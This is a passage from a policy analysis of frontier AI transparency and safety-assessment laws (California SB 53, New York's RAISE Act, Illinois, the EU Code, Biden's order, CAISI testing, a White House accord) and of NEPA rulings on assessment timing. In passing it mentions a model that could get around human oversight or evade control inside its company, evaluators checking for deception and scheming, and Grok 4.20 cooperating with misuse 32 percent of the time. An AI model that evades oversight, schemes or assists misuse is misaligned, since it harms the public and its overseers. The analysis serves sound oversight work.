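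9. the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these processes;
10. how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The list covers most of the right subjects, but a company decides how much to commit to on each. The EU's Code requires measurable risk tiers, while SB 53 makes them optional. The imaginary company from the discussion of the Code, with its three tiers for hacking ability, would satisfy the second topic. Going by the text alone, a company could also satisfy it with a single threshold so high that none of its models will come near it for years.

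Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company says much of it reflects practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. Under SB 53, a company must follow the framework it publishes, review it at least yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

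### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the day it releases the model. It must contain:

1. the company's website;
2. a way for a person to contact the company;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages it supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
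7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

These items are basic product information that a developer can supply without studying the model's effects. The assessment appears in four summaries that a large developer must add: the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

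The first of these summaries covers only the assessments a company promised in its framework, so a company that promised one kind of assessment has only one to summarise. SB 53 also sets no length, format or minimum content for a summary, despite the legislature's interest in standardised reporting.

Under California's SB 53, a company can include the required information in a larger document, such as a system card (another name for a model card), instead of writing a separate one. The leading developers published system cards long before the law, so this spares them from writing the same thing twice. But the required items can be anywhere in the card, in any order, so checking compliance means reading the whole card.

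### Summaries on internal use

Companies also use their own models, sometimes before anyone outside has access. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The developer must send these summaries every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

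This duty covers models that the public has never seen, whereas the EU's Model Report is required only when a model is placed on the market. The word "any" weakens the duty, because the company must summarize only the assessments it has made, and the law lets the company's framework set how often it makes them and how thorough they are. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them, so outsiders cannot tell how many summaries the office has received.

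### One system card against the list

The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much text these requirements can produce in practice. It is dated April 7, 2026, and runs to eight pages, including the references. It does not give the computing power used to train the model. The comparison below assumes that the model is above the 10^26 threshold and that xAI, counted together with its affiliates, is a large developer.

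| Basic item in SB 53 | What the card contains | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The company's web address | 9, shared with the contact |
| Way to contact the company | One email address | See above |
| Release date | None | 0 |
| Languages | Five by name, and "several dozen others" | 23 |
| Kinds of output | Text, plus images through a separate tool on two websites | 38 |
| Intended uses | Everyday and professional tasks, with examples | 39 |
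| Restrictions on use | No high-risk use without human oversight; users must follow the company's policy | 45 |

About 150 words cover six of the seven items, but some of the answers lack detail. The email address appears to belong to the press office, and the card does not make clear whether the model supports Swahili.

The missing release date is more important, because a reader needs it to check whether the company published on time. xAI gives only the date of the card and a remark that the model was already available to the public "as of writing". A company might give the date elsewhere. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, for example, has a table for each model with its release month and the kinds of input and output it handles. It is unclear from the text of the law whether a separate web page can fill a gap in a report that must itself contain the date.

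The four summaries take up more of the card. For the *assessments*, xAI describes tests in three areas under its own framework: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; and harmful manipulation. A separate section covers loss of control. For each area, the card briefly explains the threat, describes the tests and gives a few sentences of findings. The weapons tests are public question sets, mostly multiple choice, on topics such as faulty laboratory procedures. They measure what a model knows and do not include an uplift study with novices.

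The *results* of the tests for dangerous abilities consist of nine scores and about a page of comment. Grok 4.20 succeeded on 53 percent of the hacking challenges in CyBench, up from 43 percent for Grok 4. xAI concluded in one sentence that the model does not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and therefore does not substantially increase the risk. xAI should have compared the model with a limit instead of with its rivals, because matching rivals that were already dangerous would not make Grok safe.

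One of the findings also contradicts the card's own figures. According to the text, the model did worse than human experts on CloningScenarios, a test of planning genetic cloning experiments, but in the table the model scored 67 percent and the humans 60. The mistake makes the model look less capable in biology than its scores suggest. Under NEPA, an outside reviewer might have caught it when commenting on a draft.

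xAI did disclose some unflattering results. In an audit with simulated scenarios, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 32 percent of the time when the operator's instructions encouraged it, twice the rate for Grok 4. The card attributes this to the model's having become better at following instructions.

xAI reports that it gave outside evaluators early versions of its model to test refusals and look for deception and scheming. It does not name the evaluators, say how long they had or report what they found. SB 53 asks only for the "extent" of their involvement, so it is hard to say that xAI's disclosure falls short.

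The summary of *other steps* taken under the framework is the weakest of the four. The card mentions refusal training and filters that block questions about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. It describes the safeguards as appropriate for the model's "capability threshold" but doesn't identify the threshold or state whether the model crossed it. A reader would have to find the framework and work out which of its promises applied.

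A much longer card can satisfy the same list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to about 210 pages. Its basic items are no more detailed. The contact information is a single line, and the introduction describes the model as multilingual without listing any languages. The card differs in its treatment of risk, with 45 pages in the two main chapters on dangerous abilities. Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raised its estimate of the risk from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", and named METR as an outside tester.

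A long system card can still mislead. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that the card for this earlier pair of models overstated how far outsiders could verify its contents and understated how serious some declines in safety were. It treated weak transparency as a problem for the whole industry. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but omissions and favorable emphasis are harder to challenge.

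### What New York changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that lawmakers would pass later. She signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the entire original text. It defines large developers using California's $500 million threshold instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains.

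New York's ten framework topics, seven basic items and four summaries are now the same as California's, but some differences in the text remain. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics, a phrase missing from California's SB 53. A vague one-sentence answer on a topic would therefore be harder to defend in New York than in California.

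New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change, and pay a share of the office's costs. Like a business registration, the statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people, and it contains nothing about the model.

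The new office also receives the summaries on internal use, and it must agree to any schedule other than every three months. In California, the developer sets the schedule and tells the state. New York developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The most important long-term difference may be that the office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements through its own rules, which could let it ask for fuller summaries without new legislation.

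### What Illinois changed

The Illinois law passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with no changes in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a safety framework and a yearly independent audit only from January 1, 2028, but its transparency report requirement has no such delay. So during 2027, a large developer must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice it will use the one it already publishes for California.

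Illinois is also the only one of the three states that requires large developers to provide their four summaries in a machine-readable format, to help others verify their claims about their models. A researcher could then use a program to collect every company's summaries instead of reading hundreds of pages. But the act does not specify a common template or set of tests. If xAI reported a score on CyBench and Anthropic reported one on a different hacking test, the researcher could not tell from those scores which model is more dangerous.

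The other changes in Illinois are smaller. Like New York, Illinois requires a disclosure statement, but companies must renew it every year. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Under its law, sharing a model with outsiders mainly for research does not count as releasing it, whereas California's exemption mentions only development and evaluation. Companies send their summaries on internal use to Illinois's emergency management agency.

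Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together set a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in these states as well as elsewhere. That seems right for the basic documents. A company that wants one set of documents for all three states will have to follow the strictest rule on each point, which means New York's level of detail and Illinois's format.

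### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can end a national standard made by states. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that clause in July by 99 votes to 1.

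President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following spring. Congress has still not enacted a statute that overrides the three laws.

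All three states have planned for a possible federal law. California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but developers would still have to write the safety framework and the transparency report. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, provided that the federal law also requires independent audits. If the federal law were weaker, developers would have to comply with both unless Congress explicitly overrode the Illinois act.

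## What Executive Order 14110 made companies report, and what replaced it

Before any state passed a frontier AI law, section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on their largest models. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months, and no binding federal duty has replaced it. Developers now share information with the federal government only by agreement.

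### The reporting duties in section 4.2

A president needs a statute to make private companies hand over information, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records from any person. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine or up to a year in prison.

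The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as large, broadly useful models that could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards to block those uses. Companies had to report on three subjects:

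1. their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft;
3. the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers play the part of an attacker, and the steps the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

The third subject depended on testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had yet to write. Until NIST wrote it, companies that had run their own tests had to report the results on four dangers, and other companies had nothing to report. The four were biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of the model to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

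Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order set provisional thresholds for models and clusters, which Commerce could replace. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, a figure California's legislature later used in SB 53.

### The first survey and the proposed rule

Commerce began with a pilot survey of developers in early 2024. That July, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that agencies had completed the order's 270-day tasks on schedule. Outsiders learned little from the survey, because the Defense Production Act protects information that a company submits in confidence.

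In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed to make the reports regular. Its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), changed some of the order's thresholds:

| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
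| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second, with links of about 300 gigabits per second or faster |
| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Every three months |

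Companies would have had to report their current work and their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Without the forecast, the government might have heard about a model only after it existed, because a company could start and finish a reportable training run between two quarterly reports. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second needs about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, but even at 40 percent the run would take 29 days.

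After receiving a company's short first notice, the bureau would have sent it questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered the order's three subjects and a fourth, open-ended one, which included other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. Under the fourth subject, officials could have asked a developer how likely its model was to help an attacker and why the company considered that acceptable, but the proposal did not require them to.

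The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies, but some commenters disliked how it selected them. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

Critics, including a group of Republican state attorneys general, argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorise the reporting requirement. The act is meant to secure goods for national defense, through tools such as priority contracts and loans, and section 705 lets the government collect information for that purpose. The government was not ordering these models or financing their production. In their view, Biden had used a law about supply to begin regulating the safety of a commercial product, a step only Congress could authorise.

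Defenders of the order could point to another sentence in section 705, which allows studies of "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". The Bureau of Industry and Security had long used this power to survey other industries. In its proposal, the bureau argued that defense contractors were building AI models into military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know who made the models and whether the models were safe and reliable. Supporters could add that companies required to answer questions are still free to build and sell what they like.

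The reply is convincing for training plans, computing clusters and the protection of model weights, which are ordinary subjects for a survey of industrial capacity. It is weaker for some of the red-team results, such as whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen. Those results matter a great deal to national security but have little bearing on whether American industry can supply the armed forces. No court settled the question before the order ended.

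The legal basis for the reports, the Defense Production Act, also limited what the government could require. The government could defend a confidential survey of facts as a study of the industrial base, but it would have had a harder time using the act to make companies publish their findings, weigh the effects on the public, or explain why they had rejected other options.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148 (US Code note, reproduced by CustomsMobile). Three days later he signed another order instructing officials to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

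The proposed rule was one of those actions. Commerce never finalized it, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it only as a proposal. No company ever filed a quarterly report under it.

### Notification and assessment

A company *notifies* a government when it reports facts, such as what it is building, where, and how a test turned out. It *assesses* effects when it works out what those facts are likely to lead to, how serious that would be, and what to do about it.

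American chemical plants must report what they store and, in some cases, assess the harm it could cause, under separate rules. Each year a plant tells state and local officials which hazardous chemicals it stores and in what quantities. If it holds enough of certain dangerous substances, it must also model the worst accident it could have and estimate how far the toxic cloud or explosion would reach. Firefighters can use the list of chemicals on their way to a fire, but neighbours need the accident estimate to learn whether the cloud could reach their school.

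Section 4.2 of the order resembled the list of chemicals. The imaginary company from the discussion of the EU's Code, whose model solved 38 percent of its day-long hacking tasks, would have reported that score and the filters it had added. The Code also requires the company to decide which risk tier the score puts the model in and to justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable. The order required neither, and it did not require companies to compare a full release with a limited one or with no release, or to publish anything.

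The red-team results came closest to an impact assessment, because a company has to think about possible harms to design the tests. But the order left the officials who received the scores to interpret them. Those officials could have written their own assessment from the companies' answers, but Section 4.2 did not require them to.

The order was stronger on timing because its reports covered training that was under way or still being planned, when a developer could most easily have changed course. The EU's Model Report and the states' transparency reports are not due until release, although California also collects confidential summaries about models in internal use. NEPA, too, applies from the proposal stage, but it requires an agency to study the effects before it decides, whereas a developer could report its plan under Biden's order and carry on.

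### Testing agreements with the government

Since the revocation, federal officials have relied on testing models themselves, with the developers' consent. A small unit of NIST does this testing. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none.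 Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

These evaluations are closer to an assessment than the reports under Biden's order were, because someone other than the developer examines the model, often before release, and judges its dangers. But the evaluations concentrate on national security, and a company can decline to sign an agreement. NIST's announcement mentions no duty to publish the results or to delay a release because of them.

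The center's independence is also in doubt. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). According to ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Six months earlier, NIST had quoted the center's director, Chris Fall, on the importance of independent measurement.

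President Trump added a second channel, for models' hacking ability, on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, so a company could offer a single day. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

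Later that month, Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others had done. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what companies had agreed to or whether they were complying.

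### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

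The two-page accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, which Reuters covered in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
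| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will presumably apply. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

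Even a prompt and honest audit would cover less than an impact assessment. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work, and a company can have modest standards and still meet them. None of the four layers includes a study of how a model will affect its users or anyone else, and the only required reports go to the board. The accord does cover training, as Biden's order did, and adds an outside check that section 4.2 lacked.

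Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, a company that has no auditor on January 1 will have broken a promise to the president but will not have violated a federal rule.

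## How early the assessment must be made

Under Executive Order 14110, companies had to report on training runs they were still planning. The EU and state laws have their main deadlines at or near release, months after a developer has made some of its largest choices about a model. An assessment done to meet those deadlines can therefore come before the decision to release the model but after those earlier choices.

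An assessment comes before a decision if the people deciding have the finished study before they act, and before earlier spending has made it costly to refuse. The first condition can be checked by comparing dates, but the second is a matter of degree. If engineers finish their study of a dam the day before they close its gates, they can still prevent the flooding, but the dam has already been built and paid for.

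### Four points at which a developer commits itself

1. *Starting the training run.* The company commits a large computing budget. Once the run is under way, there are also weights that someone could steal.
2. *Using the model internally.* Staff may connect the model to the company's own code, computers and research, including the work of building the next model.
3. *Giving outsiders limited access.* Selected testers or customers get the model, and the company no longer sees everything that happens with it.
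4. *General release.* Anyone can use the model. If the company lets the public download the weights, it cannot take them back.

### The EU's deadlines

The EU's first deadline can fall as early as the start of training. Article 52(1) of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the computing threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. A company planning a very large run knows from the start that its model will meet the threshold. Under the Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, the company must then confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It must give the AI Office the text within five business days after confirming it.

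The full assessment of a particular model is due later, before the company places that model on the EU market. Until then, the Code requires only the quick tests at trigger points.

The company must send the Model Report to the AI Office by the time of release. It may send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company files an interim report without delay. The interim report gives the company's reasons for proceeding and any changes in the wider risk landscape. The test results and samples can come later, in the full report. The delay applies only to the report, and the company must still finish the assessment before release. But for up to three weeks, the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without the evidence.

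Whether the Act covers internal use is disputed, and a memorandum from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examines the arguments on both sides. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. But under recital 97, in the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model internally, including to develop or oversee other models, but this disclosure comes after the use.

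### The states' deadlines

The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly used the same words. A company can therefore publish the report at the same time as the model.

How early the assessment must be made depends mainly on what counts as deploying a model. All three laws define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party for use, so a limited preview for paying customers counts. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not, and Illinois also exempts research. A company that lets 20 businesses do their ordinary work with a new model must publish its report that day, even if general release is a month away. If the 20 businesses are mainly there to test the model, the report can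 wait. The company knows the purpose of the access best, and it has a reason to call an early preview a test, since that lets it publish later.

Companies must submit the confidential summaries on internal use every three months unless they have another schedule, which needs the state's agreement in Illinois and New York. None of the three laws sets a date for the underlying assessment.

The framework could fill that gap, because a company that promises a full review before using a model "extensively" in-house must carry out that review. But the company decides what to promise, and the laws do not define "extensively".

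Some state duties begin before training ends. California's law defines a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model, so a large company needs a published framework from that day. New York's law has the same requirement; Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. New York and Illinois also require the disclosure statement to be on file before development starts, but it contains nothing about the model.

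### A calendar for one model

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has signed the Code and trains its first frontier model in 2027, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It decides the size of the training run on the day the run starts, and notifies the Commission on the last permitted day. Staff use the model for 90 days before general release. During that time, 20 American businesses get early access for their own work. The company sends the states its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter.

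| Date in 2027 | Event | EU | States | Decisions already taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Training starts | Notice to the Commission due by January 18 | Framework published (California, New York); disclosure statement on file (New York, Illinois) | To train |
| February 15 | Training continues | Framework due, four weeks after the notice | Nothing new | To train |
| March 3 | Staff start using the model | Quick tests, if the company made this a trigger point | Whatever review the company's framework promises | To train and use internally |
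| March 31 | End of the quarter | Nothing | Summary of any assessment of internal use | To train and use internally |
| May 3 | 20 American businesses get access | Nothing, as the model is not yet on the EU market | Transparency report | To train, use internally and give limited access |
| June 1 | General release, including in the EU | Full assessment finished; Model Report or interim report filed | New report only if the model has changed substantially | All four |
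| June 22 | Model on sale for three weeks | Last day for a delayed Model Report | Nothing | All four |
| June 30 | End of the quarter | Nothing | Summary of any assessment of internal use | All four |
| December | Six months after release | Updated Model Report, with exceptions | Nothing, unless the model has changed substantially | All four |

The public has no right to read about this model's dangers until May 3, 119 days after training began and 61 days after staff started using the model. If the company can present the early access as mainly a test, the date moves to June 1.

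The March 31 summary will mention the model only if the company has assessed its internal use by then. The next summary comes 29 days after general release. With slightly different dates, the states might receive no summary before release, since a company could put a model into internal use on April 1 and release it on June 29 with no quarterly summary due in between.

NEPA's old timetable was much slower. Under the regulations in force from 1978 to 2025, an agency had to wait at least 90 days after the public notice of its draft statement before making its decision. Applied to a release on June 1, that rule would have required a complete draft by March 3, the day staff started using the model. Outsiders could have objected while the company was still deciding. In 2027, an outsider who finds a mistake in the company's reasoning on June 1 is commenting on a product already on sale.

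### The breeder reactor ruling

In the early 1970s, American judges had to decide how early the government must study a technology that does not yet exist in its final form. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then promoted and regulated nuclear power, was developing the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, which turns a common form of uranium into plutonium fuel. In about ten years, a breeder was expected to make enough fuel to refill itself and start another reactor of the same size.

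The AEC accepted that NEPA required an impact statement for each test plant. It refused to write one for the whole programme, arguing that any account of thousands of future reactors would be a look "into the crystal ball". The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, which wanted the wider study, sued. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1972), the federal trial court in Washington ruled for the agency, holding that a statement was due only when the AEC built a demonstration plant.

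The appeals court reversed that decision in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). Judge J. Skelly Wright described a dilemma. Early in research, a forecast is guesswork. Once the technology has proved itself commercially, the forecast will be accurate, but the investment "acts to compel" the use of what it paid for. A statement should therefore come late enough to contain meaningful information and early enough to influence the choice. Wright gave four questions for finding that point:

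1. How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
2. How much meaningful information is there about its effects and about the alternatives?
3. How far is the programme making commitments that cannot be undone and closing off other options?
4. How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

All four answers favoured writing the statement at once. President Nixon had promised a successful demonstration by 1980. The AEC had already estimated the radioactive waste from one commercial plant and published a cost-benefit analysis that ran past 2000. Wright reasoned that if the AEC's forecasts were good enough to persuade Congress to pay for the programme, similar forecasts would be good enough for the environmental statement. Federal spending had passed $100 million a year, and the AEC admitted that it was slowing work on other breeder designs. The agency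 expected some 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000.

Wright did not require precision. The AEC could acknowledge in its statement that some effects were unknown, and amend it as it learned more. For programmes at an earlier stage, he said agencies should check regularly, perhaps every year, whether a statement was due, and give reasons if it was not. The court also let the programme continue while the AEC wrote its study.

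The four questions stopped being law in 1976, when the Supreme Court held in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* that the duty to write a statement arises when an agency makes a proposal, and that judges may not balance factors to set an earlier date. Neither ruling would bind a private AI company training a model with its own money. The questions are still a good way to judge when a study would be useful, whether or not anyone can require one.

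Three of the questions are easy to answer for the invented model on January 4. The company expects to sell the model within five months, it is about to spend its computing budget, and the harms that the laws describe include mass deaths. The question of how much information is available is harder, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. But the company has evidence from its own smaller models and from competitors' products. The Code already requires it to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far.

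### The frost bacteria ruling

The second case, in which Judge Wright again wrote for the panel, concerned the release of altered bacteria in an open field. Some bacteria that live on plants help frost to form. Two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, had altered such bacteria so that they no longer did this, and wanted to put them on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. They needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, because it funded genetic research at the university.

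NIH had banned the release of engineered organisms in 1976, then in 1978 allowed its director to make exceptions. An advisory committee first backed the Berkeley proposal by seven votes to five. The scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee approved the new version 19 to 0, and the director approved it in June 1983. It would have been the first approved experiment of its kind to go ahead. Environmental groups sued, and a trial judge stopped the experiment about a week before it was due to start.

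In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the appeals court upheld the ban on this experiment. The obvious danger was that the bacteria would spread. NIH's only impact statement on genetic engineering, from 1976, had identified this danger and warned that ending the experiments would not stop organisms that had already escaped. Yet the record of the 1983 approval covered the risk of spreading in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the applicants' proposal. According to that sentence, few living cells would travel and natural processes would limit their survival. The court wanted NIH to examine what those few cells might do. Calling the effects unknown would not have been enough either, because the regulations then treated high uncertainty as a reason to consider a full impact statement.

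The judges lifted the trial court's wider ban on all such approvals and did not require a statement on the whole programme at that stage. But they warned that they would support an injunction against any other experiment that NIH reviewed as carelessly as this one.

*Heckler* is the more comfortable precedent for AI because it puts the decisive study just before something leaves the laboratory, roughly where the EU puts it. But NIH's 1976 statement also dealt with laboratory work. It accompanied the agency's rules for indoor experiments and covered how organisms might escape from them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a study of a model's dangers before staff use it, followed by another before release.

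### Does assessment at release come too late?

Critics of the present timing can build their case from four premises:

1. A study can change a decision only if refusing is still a realistic option when the study arrives.
2. Spending on training makes a developer less willing to refuse at release.
3. Some serious harms can happen before release.
4. The laws require a full assessment of a model only at release.

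If all four hold, the study comes too late to affect training or internal use, and it influences release less than an earlier study would have.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second follows from arithmetic. Suppose a company expects a model to earn $3 billion, cost $1 billion to train, and bring $2.5 billion in lawsuits and extra safeguards. Before training, the project would lose $500 million, so the company should drop it. After training, the $1 billion is already spent and releasing the model brings in $500 million more than shelving it, so the same finding about its risks would no longer stop the project.

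The case for early assessment is weaker for AI than for breeder reactors in one respect, because a developer can still easily change a finished model by adding filters or restricting who may use it, whereas a reactor is hard to redesign after construction. A study at release can therefore considerably influence how a company releases a model, even if it comes too late to affect whether the company builds it.

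The third premise is built into the state laws, which define catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. Before release, a thief can steal the weights, and a model with access to the company's systems can evade control there. Other dangers mostly arise only after release. For example, a terrorist cannot get help with a pathogen from an unreleased model without working at the company or stealing the model.

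The fourth claim is true of the legal minimum, with two exceptions. The EU requires quick tests earlier, and a company's framework under state law may commit it to a full review before internal use. Neither guarantees that anyone has finished a full assessment by March 3.

The usual reply, that nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, is a strong objection to requiring the whole assessment in January. Wright would have accepted much of it, since he wrote that NEPA "requires predictions, but not prophecy". But the objection doesn't explain why a full assessment should wait until June, because the model in the calendar exists in early March and the company can test it then as well as it can in May.

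Defenders can also argue that updates make up for late timing, and the EU's update rules are fairly demanding. A company must revise its Model Report when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the revision, the company must finish it before releasing the change. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Incidents must be reported sooner. The company has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property.

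The states require less. A developer must publish a new transparency report for a substantially modified model and review its framework yearly, but no state law requires it to reassess the risks of an unchanged model on a fixed date. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, and the developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving it. As Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains, the auditor checks compliance with the law, so the audit need not include a new assessment of any model.

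Updates to an assessment are valuable because people find new uses for a model after release. But they cannot recover stolen weights or a model that the public has already downloaded, just as NIH could not have recovered bacteria once they were released in a field. In the breeder case, Wright let the AEC amend its statement later but still required it to write one early.

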